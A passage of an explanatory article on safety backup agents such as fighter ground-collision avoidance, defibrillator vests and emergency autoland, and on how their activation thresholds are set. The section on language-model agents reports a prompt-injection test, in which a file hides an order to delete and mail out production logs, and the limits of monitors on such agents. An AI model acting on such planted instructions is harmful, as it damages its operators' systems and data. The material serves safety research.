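# Safety backup agents that take control in dangerous conditions, and how their activation thresholds are set

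## What a safety backup agent is and how it can fail

A safety backup agent is a supervisory system that takes control from the primary controller when it classifies conditions as unsafe. It monitors without intervening for nearly all of its operating life. The primary controller is the person or system normally in control, such as a pilot, a driver, a machine operator, an autopilot, or software that has learned its task from data. Examples of backup agents include automatic emergency braking in cars, protective stops that halt factory robots when someone walks too close, and systems that pull aircraft out of dives or deliver an electric shock to a failing heart.

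Run-time assurance is a design in which a simple, verified monitor and backup controller keep a less trusted primary controller within safe limits during operation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the design is attractive because engineers can verify the small backup instead of the complicated primary controller, and need not repeat the work each time the primary controller changes. In their opening example, the less trusted controller is a human.

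In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona turned his F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity and lost consciousness. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up". His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled its nose up, and it cleared the ground by less than 3,000 feet. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, a US Air Force account by Thuloweit, the student recalls waking to the word "recover", seeing the ground coming and beginning to pull up. The automatic recovery was already under way by then.

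### The parts of the agent

Every backup agent needs sensors or another source of data about the world. On the F-16, the navigation equipment supplies the aircraft's position and motion, and a stored digital map supplies the height of the terrain. The monitor compares the system's present or predicted state with the activation threshold, the condition that makes the agent act. Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. Its threshold is reached when this path touches the terrain profile, with a safety buffer added.

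The recovery action is what the agent does after it takes control. In the F-16, the agent always rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls about 5 g. Engineers can verify this fixed manoeuvre in advance, whereas a more sophisticated system might compute the best escape for each case. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots liked the fixed manoeuvre because it matched their training.

After a backup agent intervenes, control has to return to the primary controller. Auto GCAS holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Some agents return control as soon as the threshold condition is no longer met, which risks switching on and off in quick succession. Others keep control until a person has inspected the problem and reset them.

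The last part is the override, which lets a person cancel or prevent the agent's action, or switch the agent off. An F-16 pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues call this ordering critical to the system's acceptance. The ordering also leaves deliberate gaps in protection, since Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

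### Warnings, autopilots and stop buttons

The voice in the Arizona cockpit was a warning, which relies on the person to act. According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance from the US aviation regulator, alerts are meant to attract the crew's attention, tell them what is abnormal and, in modern systems, advise them what they might do. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an alert. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts a pilot's total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds, nearly three times as long as the student's aircraft took to lose 9,000 feet.

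A warning and a backup agent can also work in sequence. Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer behind modern ground-proximity warnings, described an automatic pull-up for airliners to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). It would wait six to nine seconds or more after the spoken "pull up" to give the crew time to act first. An airliner approaching rising ground may have time for that delay, but a fighter in a steep dive does not.

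An autopilot and a backup agent may use the same hardware, but they have different roles. Airliners routinely land in fog with the autopilot as the primary controller. Emergency Autoland, made by the avionics company Garmin, also lands an aircraft without a pilot's help, but only after something has gone wrong. This difference affects certification. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that Garmin could certify the system to lower reliability standards than an airliner's, on the argument that a flight whose pilots are incapacitated has poor prospects anyway.

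An emergency stop button has only a recovery action. A person takes the place of the sensors, monitor and threshold, so a faulty sensor cannot set the button off. But the button does not help if the person has not noticed the danger or cannot reach it in time.

### Four ways an intervention can start

Auto GCAS and emergency braking start automatically because asking a person first would use up the little time left to act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in automated decisions, observes that nobody can correct emergency braking while it happens, but that someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within a range set by law.

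Where there is more time, the agent can start automatically after a period in which the person can cancel. The wearable cardioverter-defibrillator, a vest for patients at temporary risk of sudden cardiac death, works this way. Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024), in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, give the usual settings at their Berlin hospital. A heart rate above 150 to 160 beats a minute could start a 60-second countdown, and a rate above 200 to 210 could start a 25-second one. The vest vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders aloud, and the patient can press a button to withhold the shock. The button also tests whether the patient is conscious. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* explains that a patient who has passed out will not press it and so receives the shock.

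Patients also use the button to hold back a shock when the vest has correctly detected a dangerous rhythm. In *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure*, a study of 1,300 patients, 24 had sustained dangerous rhythms. The vest correctly shocked seven of them, and the other 17 held the shock back. A patient who is awake may have good reason to do that, so a cancelled activation is poor evidence of a false alarm.

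The operator can also start an intervention. The F-16's requirements let the pilot trigger the recovery by hand, which would suit someone who is disoriented but aware of it. Passengers can activate Autoland as well, using a button within reach of both them and the pilot, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024). A passenger can see that the pilot has collapsed, while the monitor can only infer this from signs such as a long period without input. A passenger can also press the button by mistake, and there is a delay of up to ten seconds to cancel, depending on the aircraft. After an automatic start the delay is two minutes, and a pilot can disconnect the system at any time after that.

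The first use of Autoland in a real emergency combined these arrangements. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that on 20 December 2025 a King Air turboprop with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed near Denver while the system announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. Both pilots were conscious throughout and chose not to cancel. In King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the operator attributes their decision to cloud, mountains, icing, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the fact that they could use the system only in full or not at all.

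Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a ten-level scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and engineers still use it to classify such designs. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. In the version reproduced in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the computer at level 5 carries out a suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) puts automatic ground collision avoidance at level 7. The defibrillator vest and Autoland's automatic start belong at level 6. Autoland fits the scale badly when the operator or a passenger starts it, because a person alone decides to begin, which is near the bottom of the scale,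 but the computer chooses the airport and lands the plane, which is near the top. The scale also assumes a single person, so it has no separate place for a passenger who overrules or stands in for the pilot.

### Missed, nuisance and erroneous activations

A missed activation is a failure to act when intervention was required. An unneeded activation is an intervention that was not required, and it can be either a nuisance or an erroneous activation. A nuisance activation occurs when the system works as designed but the design makes it act too readily. An erroneous activation comes from a fault or from wrong data. Adjusting the threshold may prevent nuisance activations, but a broken sensor needs repair, or a check that detects the failure and keeps the agent from acting on it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an extreme case for the F-16, in which a failed navigation unit could, without such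 checks, lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Other fields have their own terms for unneeded activations. Drivers call them phantom braking, chemical plant engineers spurious trips, cardiologists inappropriate therapy or inappropriate shocks, and fighter pilots false fly-ups. None of these terms distinguishes a fault from an over-cautious design, so a count of phantom braking events, for example, may include both.

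The defibrillator data let us roughly separate erroneous activations from nuisance ones. Dang and colleagues counted 3,019 false alarms among 134 patients. Of these, 2,917 came from a corrupted signal, which a loose electrode can produce, and correspond to erroneous activations. In the other 102, the vest misread a real heart rhythm, for example by classing a harmless fast heartbeat as dangerous, which is closer to a nuisance activation. None of the false alarms ended in a shock. Patients cancelled 61 per cent of them, and the rest stopped without anyone pressing the button.

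In a piloted aircraft, whether an activation is a nuisance depends partly on what the pilot would have done. The F-16's developers counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it came later than an alert pilot would have acted. Altunkaya and Özkol add that the strength of the manoeuvre also matters, since a pilot who feels a gentle pull-up may conclude that a harder one, begun later, would have been enough. By this reasoning, the King Air landing is hard to classify. The equipment worked as designed and the pilots could have flown the aircraft themselves, which suggests a nuisance, but they judged its help worth keeping.

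Unneeded activations can lead to missed ones, because people switch off or stop using an agent that interrupts them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn it off. In the Berlin study, one patient stopped wearing the vest because of frequent false alarms and then suffered sudden cardiac death. Across the whole group, however, Dang and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced the number of hours patients wore the vest.

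Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The monitor works from imperfect measurements and an uncertain forecast, so a real emergency and a harmless situation can look alike near the threshold. Suppose doctors raise the vest's lower limit from 150 beats a minute to 180. Fewer patients will set off the siren by climbing stairs, but a dangerous rhythm at 170 will now pass without an alarm. Similarly, an F-16 pilot who selects smaller buffers can fly low without interruption but has less room for an error in the map. Better information can reduce both errors. The vest, for example, also analyses the shape of the heart's electrical signal, which helps distinguish two rhythms of equal speed. With the sensors and prediction method fixed, the designer has to choose which error to reduce, and the right choice depends on how much harm each one does. Hobbs and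 colleagues contrast the fighter, where an unneeded pull-up can ruin the mission, with an elevator door, where reopening too often is better than closing on someone.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can be used to work out where a threshold should lie once someone has assigned a weight to each error, and engineers can calculate how much distance a machine needs to stop. Both results depend on the assumptions behind them. Simulation can test far more emergencies than anyone could stage with real aircraft; Altunkaya and Özkol simulated 850 dives, and their design avoided the ground in 849. For collisions between aircraft, simulations are usually used to calculate the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the backup agent divided by the risk without it. A ratio below one means the agent improves safety. Analysts commonly count near misses instead of collisions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance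 Systems* (2025) gives the standard definition of a near miss as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Flight tests then show whether the real aircraft behaves like the model.

Experiments with drivers, pilots and patients measure what a simulation has to assume about people, such as how fast they react. Service records cover real use, but they seldom show what would have happened without the agent. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots, including the Arizona student, although he was awake and pulling on the stick before the end. Knowing what would have happened without the agent can matter a lot. Several patient registries reported that the defibrillator vest prevents sudden death, but the only randomised trial found no significant benefit, perhaps because its participants wore the vest for a median of 18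 hours a day, compared with more than 22 in earlier registries.

Surveys and interviews can explain why people leave an agent on or switch it off, though people's predictions of their own behavior are weaker evidence than their actual behavior. Accident investigations reconstruct missed and erroneous activations in far more detail than any database, but they can't show how often these failures happen because they only start after a bad outcome. Regulations and technical standards record who may set a threshold and who may override it, but judging whether those people chose well requires the other kinds of evidence.

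## How the monitor works out that recovery is about to become impossible

A backup agent's recovery action takes time and distance, so the monitor has to find the last moment at which the action would still succeed. In a run-time assurance design, it runs a check many times a second. The primary controller proposes a command, such as a throttle setting or a steering angle. The monitor predicts the state this command would lead to one step later and checks whether the backup controller could still recover from there. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the backup controller replaces or adjusts it.

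The monitor checks the next state because checking the present one would come a step late, after the command had already used up the margin. It only needs to predict what the backup controller would do, which is easier because engineers designed that controller. It doesn't need to forecast what the primary controller will do over the next ten seconds, which would be guesswork for a human driver.

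### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Assume that its brakes can slow it by 6 m/s² and that 0.3 s pass between the monitor's decision and full braking. At speed v, with delay t and braking a, the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. The delay accounts for 20 × 0.3 = 6 m and the braking for 400/12 = 33.3 m, so the car needs 39.3 m. Now suppose that a driver, and not the car, has to apply the brakes, and takes 1.5 s to react to a warning. The car covers 30 m before it starts to slow, and needs 63.3 m in all.

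The difference of 24 m is the distance the car travels at this speed in the extra 1.2 s the driver needs. Between 63.3 m and 39.3 m from the obstacle, a warning comes too late for this driver to stop in time, but automatic braking doesn't need to start yet. If the car only gave a warning, at 39.3 m, the driver would hit the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

A designer who relies on warnings therefore has to issue them when the car is at least 63.3 m away, a distance at which many drivers need no help. An attentive driver might plan to start braking 55 m away, at 4 m/s², and stop 5 m short. The warning would sound 0.4 s before they touched the pedal, and they would probably find it a nuisance. Automatic braking set to activate at the last possible moment would not activate, because the driver would slow down fast enough that the car could always stop in time.

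The car can also warn at 63.3 m and brake at 39.3 m if the driver has not responded. But that gives the driver only 1.2 s to respond, and this driver needs 1.5 s. The automatic brakes would start slowing the car 33.3 m from the obstacle, the same point at which the driver would have begun braking. To let this driver act first, the designer would have to trigger the warning farther from the obstacle and accept more nuisance warnings.

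### The safe set

The stopping distance is a simple case of a general method. Engineers describe a system by its state, x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. A requirement such as "do not hit the obstacle" defines a set of allowed states, A. From some allowed states, the system can no longer avoid breaking the requirement. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The safe set, S, therefore contains only the allowed states from which the backup controller can keep the system within A indefinitely.

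The property that makes this work is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it while that controller is running. In symbols, with S lying inside A,

if x(t₀) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀.

As long as the monitor accepts only commands that leave the system in S, the backup controller always has a way out.

The safe set depends on both the danger and the recovery action. Better brakes enlarge it, and so does being able to steer into an empty lane as well as brake. A larger safe set lets the agent wait longer before acting, which reduces nuisance activations without adding missed ones. Control theorists call the largest safe set that any controller could achieve the viability kernel. Outside it, no recovery action can prevent the accident.

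### Computing the boundary beforehand or simulating the recovery

An explicit monitor uses a boundary that engineers computed in advance. They look for a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, with d as the distance to the obstacle, that function is

h = d − 0.3v − v²/12.

The monitor only has to evaluate h at the predicted distance and speed and check its sign. Finding h is difficult. For systems with many variables, the known methods are slow or fail, and they often produce a set of recoverable states much smaller than the true one, so the agent acts earlier than it needs to.

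At every step, an implicit monitor simulates the recovery action from the predicted next state instead of using such a formula. It checks that the resulting path stays within the allowed states and ends in a backup set, a small group of states in which the system can remain safely. A car's backup set might be standing still, an aeroplane's might be a circular holding pattern, and a spacecraft's might be an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. Without the backup set requirement, a five-second simulation could find no problem even if an accident would happen in the sixth second. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system is an implicit monitor.

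Simulation works well in a changing environment, because a new obstacle can be added as new data. But its errors grow with the length of the simulated path, and the monitor checks only a finite number of points along it, so it can miss a brief violation between two points. Hobbs and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. The larger the backup set engineers can work out beforehand, the shorter the path the monitor has to simulate.

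The primary controller can also supply the recovery plan. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lets it leave the region in which the backup controller can guarantee safety, provided that at each step it proposes a sequence of future commands that would return the system to that region. The monitor simulates the sequence and, if it works, applies the first command and stores the rest. If the primary controller later fails to produce a workable sequence, the system follows the stored commands back. This allows a simple backup controller with a small safe region to protect a primary controller that operates well outside that region, but it requires more computation during operation.

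### Switching and filtering

In the Simplex architecture, a switch passes either the primary controller's command or the backup controller's, never a mixture. This suits a fixed recovery such as the F-16's pull-up, but the intervention is abrupt. Near the boundary, the switch may also flip back and forth quickly, which engineers call chatter. Chatter wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

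A filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. The most common kind uses a control barrier function, which is a function h like the one above with an additional rule about how fast it may fall. If the system moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, the rule is

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. Far inside the safe set, α(h) is large and the inequality allows h to fall quickly. At the boundary, the inequality does not allow h to fall, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

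Many commands may satisfy the inequality. The filter picks the one closest to the command that the primary controller wanted, u_des, by solving a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the inequality and the limits of the actuators.

If the desired command already satisfies the inequality, the answer is that command and the filter changes nothing.

For the car, ignoring the 0.3 s delay, h is d − v²/12 and the command u is the acceleration. With α(h) = kh, where the designer chooses the constant k, the inequality becomes

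u ≤ 6(kh/v − 1).

With k = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the limit on acceleration at 100 m from the obstacle is 14 m/s², more than the car could reach. At 53.3 m the limit is zero, so the driver can no longer accelerate. At 43.3 m the car has to brake at 3 m/s² or more, and at 33.3 m it has to brake at its maximum of 6 m/s². If k is doubled, the limit reaches zero at 43.3 m instead of 53.3 m, so the intervention starts later and builds up faster. A filter therefore has no single activation threshold. The designer uses h to set the safety limit and α to set how gradually the agent approaches it.

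The choice of h also determines whether the filter works. The optimisation must have a solution everywhere in the safe set, and for the car it does, because full braking always satisfies the inequality. Using the distance alone, h = d, would not work, because the distance shrinks at a rate of v whatever the brakes are doing at that instant. The command would not appear in the inequality, so the filter could not enforce the inequality by adjusting the command.

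Hobbs and colleagues simulated a car driving at a wall with the accelerator fully down. They tested switches and filters, each in one version that used a precomputed boundary and another that simulated the recovery. The method of finding the boundary made little difference to the car's behaviour. The switches went straight from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters eased off earlier and kept the car slightly further from the limit. Filters suit machines that often work near their limits, where repeated hard interventions would be intolerable. Switches are easier to check and explain, which matters more when activations are rare.

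### Several dangers at once

An unmanned aircraft may have to avoid the ground, other aircraft and prohibited airspace at the same time. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, includes an architecture for this case. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, several parallel recovery functions back up one untrusted primary controller, and a switch selects among them. The standard's first edition used the Simplex architecture, and the second also allowed filters.

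Engineers can test separate recovery functions individually and add more later, but the switch becomes harder to verify. One research design copies what a pilot would do and deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might climb to avoid a hill and enter prohibited airspace. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs considerably more and takes longer to develop.

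The same architecture can include monitors for conditions other than danger. A failure monitor checks for stale or missing sensor data. An interlock monitor blocks a recovery that would itself cause harm, such as a sudden movement by a robot physically attached to another.

### Handing control back

Engineers call an agent unlatched if it returns control as soon as the threshold condition is no longer met, and latched if it waits for a separate release condition. The release condition can be a reset by a person, a fixed time, or a particular state of the system.

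The braking car's monitor assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², but on a dry road the brakes might achieve 8 m/s². In that case, about 0.7 s after the brakes take hold, the remaining distance would again exceed the calculated stopping distance. An unlatched agent would then release the brakes with the car still moving at 14 m/s. If the driver had fainted with a foot on the accelerator, the car would speed up until the monitor triggered again. A latched agent could keep braking until the car stopped or the driver clearly took over.

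The drawback of latching is that an unneeded activation locks out the primary controller for longer. In an extreme case, the design by Abate and colleagues, the backup controller keeps control permanently once the primary controller has failed to show a way back. That may be reasonable for software with a suspected fault, but a driver would be unlikely to accept it after one late reaction.

### What the guarantees assume

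A system that starts in the safe set is mathematically guaranteed to stay there as long as the sensors report the true state, the model predicts the motion correctly and a recovery exists. If any of these conditions fails, the guarantee no longer applies and the system may leave the safe set.

If the sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, the monitor commands braking at an indicated 39.3 m, when the true distance is 34.3 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s. Engineers guard against bad data by checking that each component is still sending signals and that the values fall within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor but miss a 5 m error, because the reading is still within that range.

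A wrong model does more damage here. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the same monitor still acts at 39.3 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 11.5 m/s. The usual remedy is to design for a range of conditions. Engineers add a disturbance term to the barrier inequality and require the inequality to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. An implicit monitor can likewise simulate a range of possible recovery paths. For the car, this means always assuming 4 m/s², which moves the threshold from 39.3 m to 56 m. On a dry road, the agent will then sometimes brake when it could have waited. The width of the assumed range therefore helps determine the threshold, even though it appears in the specification as a statement about roads.

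Sometimes no recovery exists. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the car is already outside the safe set and would hit the pedestrian at about 10.6 m/s even if the monitor reacted perfectly. The agent should still brake, because a slower impact does less harm, but safety is no longer guaranteed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend giving a filter a conventional backup controller for such states, because the filter's optimisation may have no solution there. A recovery can also protect against one danger but not another. For example, braking hard may avoid a collision ahead but cause one with a lorry close behind.

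*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that learn a predictive model of their surroundings, adds that the computer has to solve the filter's optimisation problem in time. It also recommends measuring delays, false alarms and successful recoveries, because an agent that keeps stopping unnecessarily has not resolved the conflict between safety and usefulness.

### Learned controllers and learned monitors

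Run-time assurance appeals to developers of neural controllers because the monitor can work without information about the network's internals. It checks each of the network's commands as it would a pilot's. Developers can also use the filter during training, when a network tries many bad actions. The usual alternative is to penalise unsafe behaviour, which makes it less likely but does not guarantee safety once the controller is in use. Hobbs and colleagues regard the best way to combine filters with training as an open question.

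Even the backup controller can be a neural network, as long as something more reliable checks its output. The monitor simulates each recovery the network generates and accepts it only if the simulation ends in the backup set. If a later recovery fails this check, the system uses the last one that passed.

A learned monitor is harder to justify because no further safeguard catches its mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that developers should place little trust in learned components and guard them with simpler ones. They acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning. They therefore propose layers of protection, in which a guard that relies on learned perception has its own simpler or differently built guard, and the lowest layer uses conventional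 engineering.

Safety layers help only if they fail independently. If the primary controller and the monitor use the same network to detect pedestrians, both may miss the same person, and the monitor will then calculate correctly but for an empty road. Testing alone also can't show whether a learned monitor is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby put the usual requirement for critical systems at less than one failure in a billion demands, and nobody can test anywhere near that many.

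### Agents built on language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to software agents in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files, shopping online or steering a vehicle. Most existing safeguards for language models have a monitor that classifies each proposed output as acceptable or not, but their only recovery action is to block unacceptable outputs.

Refusing an action works when the system can safely do nothing. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent that manages files. Baheri and Wei reduced the situation to four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write and whether someone has confirmed the change. They used logs to estimate what each type of action leads to and how uncertain each estimate is. They then worked backwards from the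 end of the task to find the highest probability of harm that any sequence of permitted actions could cause. The method removes actions from the permitted list until this probability falls below a limit chosen by a person, in this case 5 per cent. The limit holds with 95 per cent confidence for any model whose actions are filtered through this list, so the operator can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

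They tested the filter with a scripted agent and with small open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, seven controllers in all, for 150 episodes each. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the filter, between zero and 84.7 per cent of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. The largest model completed its task in 55.3 per cent of episodes with or without the filter. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent with the filter, because after a blocked action it went back and asked for the confirmation it had skipped.

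The logs used to build the filter contained no harmful episodes. Baheri and Wei treated actions missing from the logs as highly uncertain, so the filter blocked those that could lead to harm. A simpler filter that took the logs at face value certified a risk of zero, and an adversarial controller then caused harm every time. The guarantee depends on the four facts covering everything relevant. A statistical test detected the gap when the researchers deliberately left out the confirmation, but no such test can prove that a description is complete.

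The method also assumes that the agent can halt safely at any moment. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) disputes this assumption for agents in general. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a safeguard blocks its next command, the car keeps moving and crashes. In terms of safe sets, refusal is a valid recovery only if the stationary system is in a backup set. This condition usually holds for most file systems, but not for a moving vehicle.

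They therefore trained a small language model to serve as both monitor and backup controller. The model learns to estimate

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

where ℓ is the distance from failure, such as the gap between the car and the nearest obstacle. V is the closest the system would come to failure if it did its best to stay safe from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, so V is a learned counterpart of the function h.

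In a simulated driving task, the agent received only a written description of the road and had to steer past obstacles at constant speed. The safeguard, using its learned recovery policy to steer, reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version with direct access to the true positions reached the goal in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 per cent and failed in 59.4 per cent. Newer models, or GPT-5 with more reasoning, might do considerably better.

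Pandya and colleagues also compared recovery with refusal, in which the safeguard stops the run. Refusal had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the crash, but the car reached its goal no more often than without any safeguard. Adding a good recovery policy to the same monitor barely helped, because the monitor detected only actions that would cause a crash on the next step, when it was too late to recover. How early a monitor must intervene depends on how much time its recovery policy needs, so the researchers trained the two together.

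The learned monitor still made serious errors. It caused few unneeded activations, flagging only about 1 per cent of the actions that a good recovery could have corrected, but it flagged in advance only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. A conventional monitor with a correct model would not miss unrecoverable actions in this way, but nobody has such a model for most of the tasks given to language models. A second test, in which an agent had to keep a shopping cart under $50, used only eight starting carts. The safeguard succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o without special training.

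Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single safeguard could be enough for such agents. Before the agent acts, a safeguard can check whether its plan matches the user's intentions. It can check whether the surroundings are suitable only once the agent has observed them, and whether a movement is physically safe only while the movement is under way. They propose a separate monitor for each check, where each monitor's guarantee becomes the next one's assumption. They have not yet tested this design in a working system.

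The safety limit may also become adjustable. Pandya and colleagues trained their safeguard for one fixed definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter that takes its constraints as written instructions and adapts to them while running. An operator could then change what counts as unsafe without retraining the filter, but a misread instruction would also change the limit.

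Pandya and colleagues also tested a safeguard that could only give advice. A language model played the driver, and the safeguard advised it when its intended action looked dangerous. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the safeguard only had to choose when to give the advice and how to word it. Advice cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary simulated driver, and from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with a driver that heeded only advice that sounded urgent.

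## Where the threshold should lie and who should act, in theory

The car in the earlier example had to start braking 39.3 m from the obstacle on a dry road, or 56 m on a wet one. A monitor that can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones will sometimes trigger braking too early or too late, whatever distance is chosen as the threshold. The best threshold depends on how likely the road is to be wet and how bad each error would be.

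### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes choices of this kind. Engineers developed it to decide when a blip on a radar screen should count as a target. Each situation is either dangerous or safe, and the monitor either acts or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Acting in a dangerous situation is a hit, and failing to act in one is a miss, or missed activation. Acting in a safe situation is a false alarm, whether the activation is nuisance or erroneous, and not acting in one is a correct rejection.

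Suppose a monitor combines its measurements into a single danger score. In safe situations the scores form a bell curve centred on 0, and in dangerous ones a bell curve centred on 5.4, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 3.09, the agent acts in 99 per cent of dangerous situations and 0.1 per cent of safe ones. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 raises these rates to 99.8 and 0.62 per cent. Raising it to 4 reduces them to 92 and 0.003 per cent.

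The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from an agent that never acts to one that always does. Moving the threshold moves the agent along the curve, while better sensors shift the curve towards perfect detection with no false alarms. Swets, a psychologist, proposed the curve as a test of whether a measure of accuracy is valid. The hit rate alone is a poor measure because a designer can always raise it by lowering the threshold.

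Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, explain that the simple ROC curve suits dangers inside a machine, such as an engine fire or low oil pressure. With terrain or traffic, the outcome also depends on where the vehicle goes next and how the person responds. An alert about a real obstacle counts as a hit on the curve even if it comes too late to prevent the crash.

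James Kuchar, an aeronautical engineer at MIT, devised a version called the system operating characteristic, which covers the whole system. For each moment when an alert could sound, the analyst estimates how likely the situation is to end safely without the alert and with it. The first is the probability that the alert is unnecessary, and the second is the probability that it succeeds. Plotting one against the other shows how many unnecessary alerts a designer must accept for each gain in safety.

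*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applied the method to rear-end collision warnings and found that uncertainty about the driver's response time limited performance far more than sensor errors did. In the example on Hansman's slides, the most common response time is 1.07 s, but some drivers take more than 3 s. Automatic braking has a short, measurable delay that varies little, so with the same sensors it has a better curve than a warning does.

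Some situations are neither clearly dangerous nor clearly safe. Two aircraft that pass 520 feet apart at the same height fall 20 feet outside the standard definition of a near miss, but few pilots would call an alert about them false. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) treats such an event as partly dangerous and partly safe, so an alert can count as partly a hit and partly a false alarm.

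### The cost rule

Let q be the probability, given everything the monitor has measured, that harm will follow unless the agent acts. Let C be the cost of an unneeded activation and B the net benefit of a needed one, meaning the harm it prevents minus any harm it does. Acting gains B with probability q and loses C with probability 1 − q. On average, it is better than not acting when

qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(C + B).

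If B equals C, the agent should act when harm is more likely than not. If B is 1,000 times C, it should act when q exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The car should then brake at 56 m even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that the road is wet and the driver will crash. Braking will needlessly annoy the driver 99 times in 100, but preventing the one crash does about ten times as much good as all that annoyance does harm.

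The consequences of a mistake can change while the evidence stays the same. Hansman gives the example of engine-fire alerts, which an airliner's computer suppresses during take-off because a false alarm is especially harmful then, as it could lead the crew to abandon the take-off at high speed. B also depends on the recovery action. If the recovery works only half the time, B roughly halves, and the probability of harm at which the agent should act about doubles.

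Many designers set the threshold on something other than q. Winder and Kuchar (2000), in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*, compare three systems for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways:

- The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft strays into a forbidden strip between the two approach paths.
- A NASA design alerts pilots when it predicts a near collision within a set time.
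- An MIT design predicts what would happen if the endangered aircraft turned away and climbed now. It alerts when the probability of a collision during this escape reaches 0.001.

Straying from a path is easy to detect but not always dangerous. Predicting a specific collision helps avoid unnecessary alerts, but the prediction may come too late to escape. The MIT rule, like the F-16's ground collision avoidance, keeps an escape open, but it gives the designer less control over false alarms. Its figure of 0.001 resembles the threshold for B = 1,000C, but it refers to the risk that the escape fails, while that threshold refers to the risk of doing nothing.

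### When danger is rare

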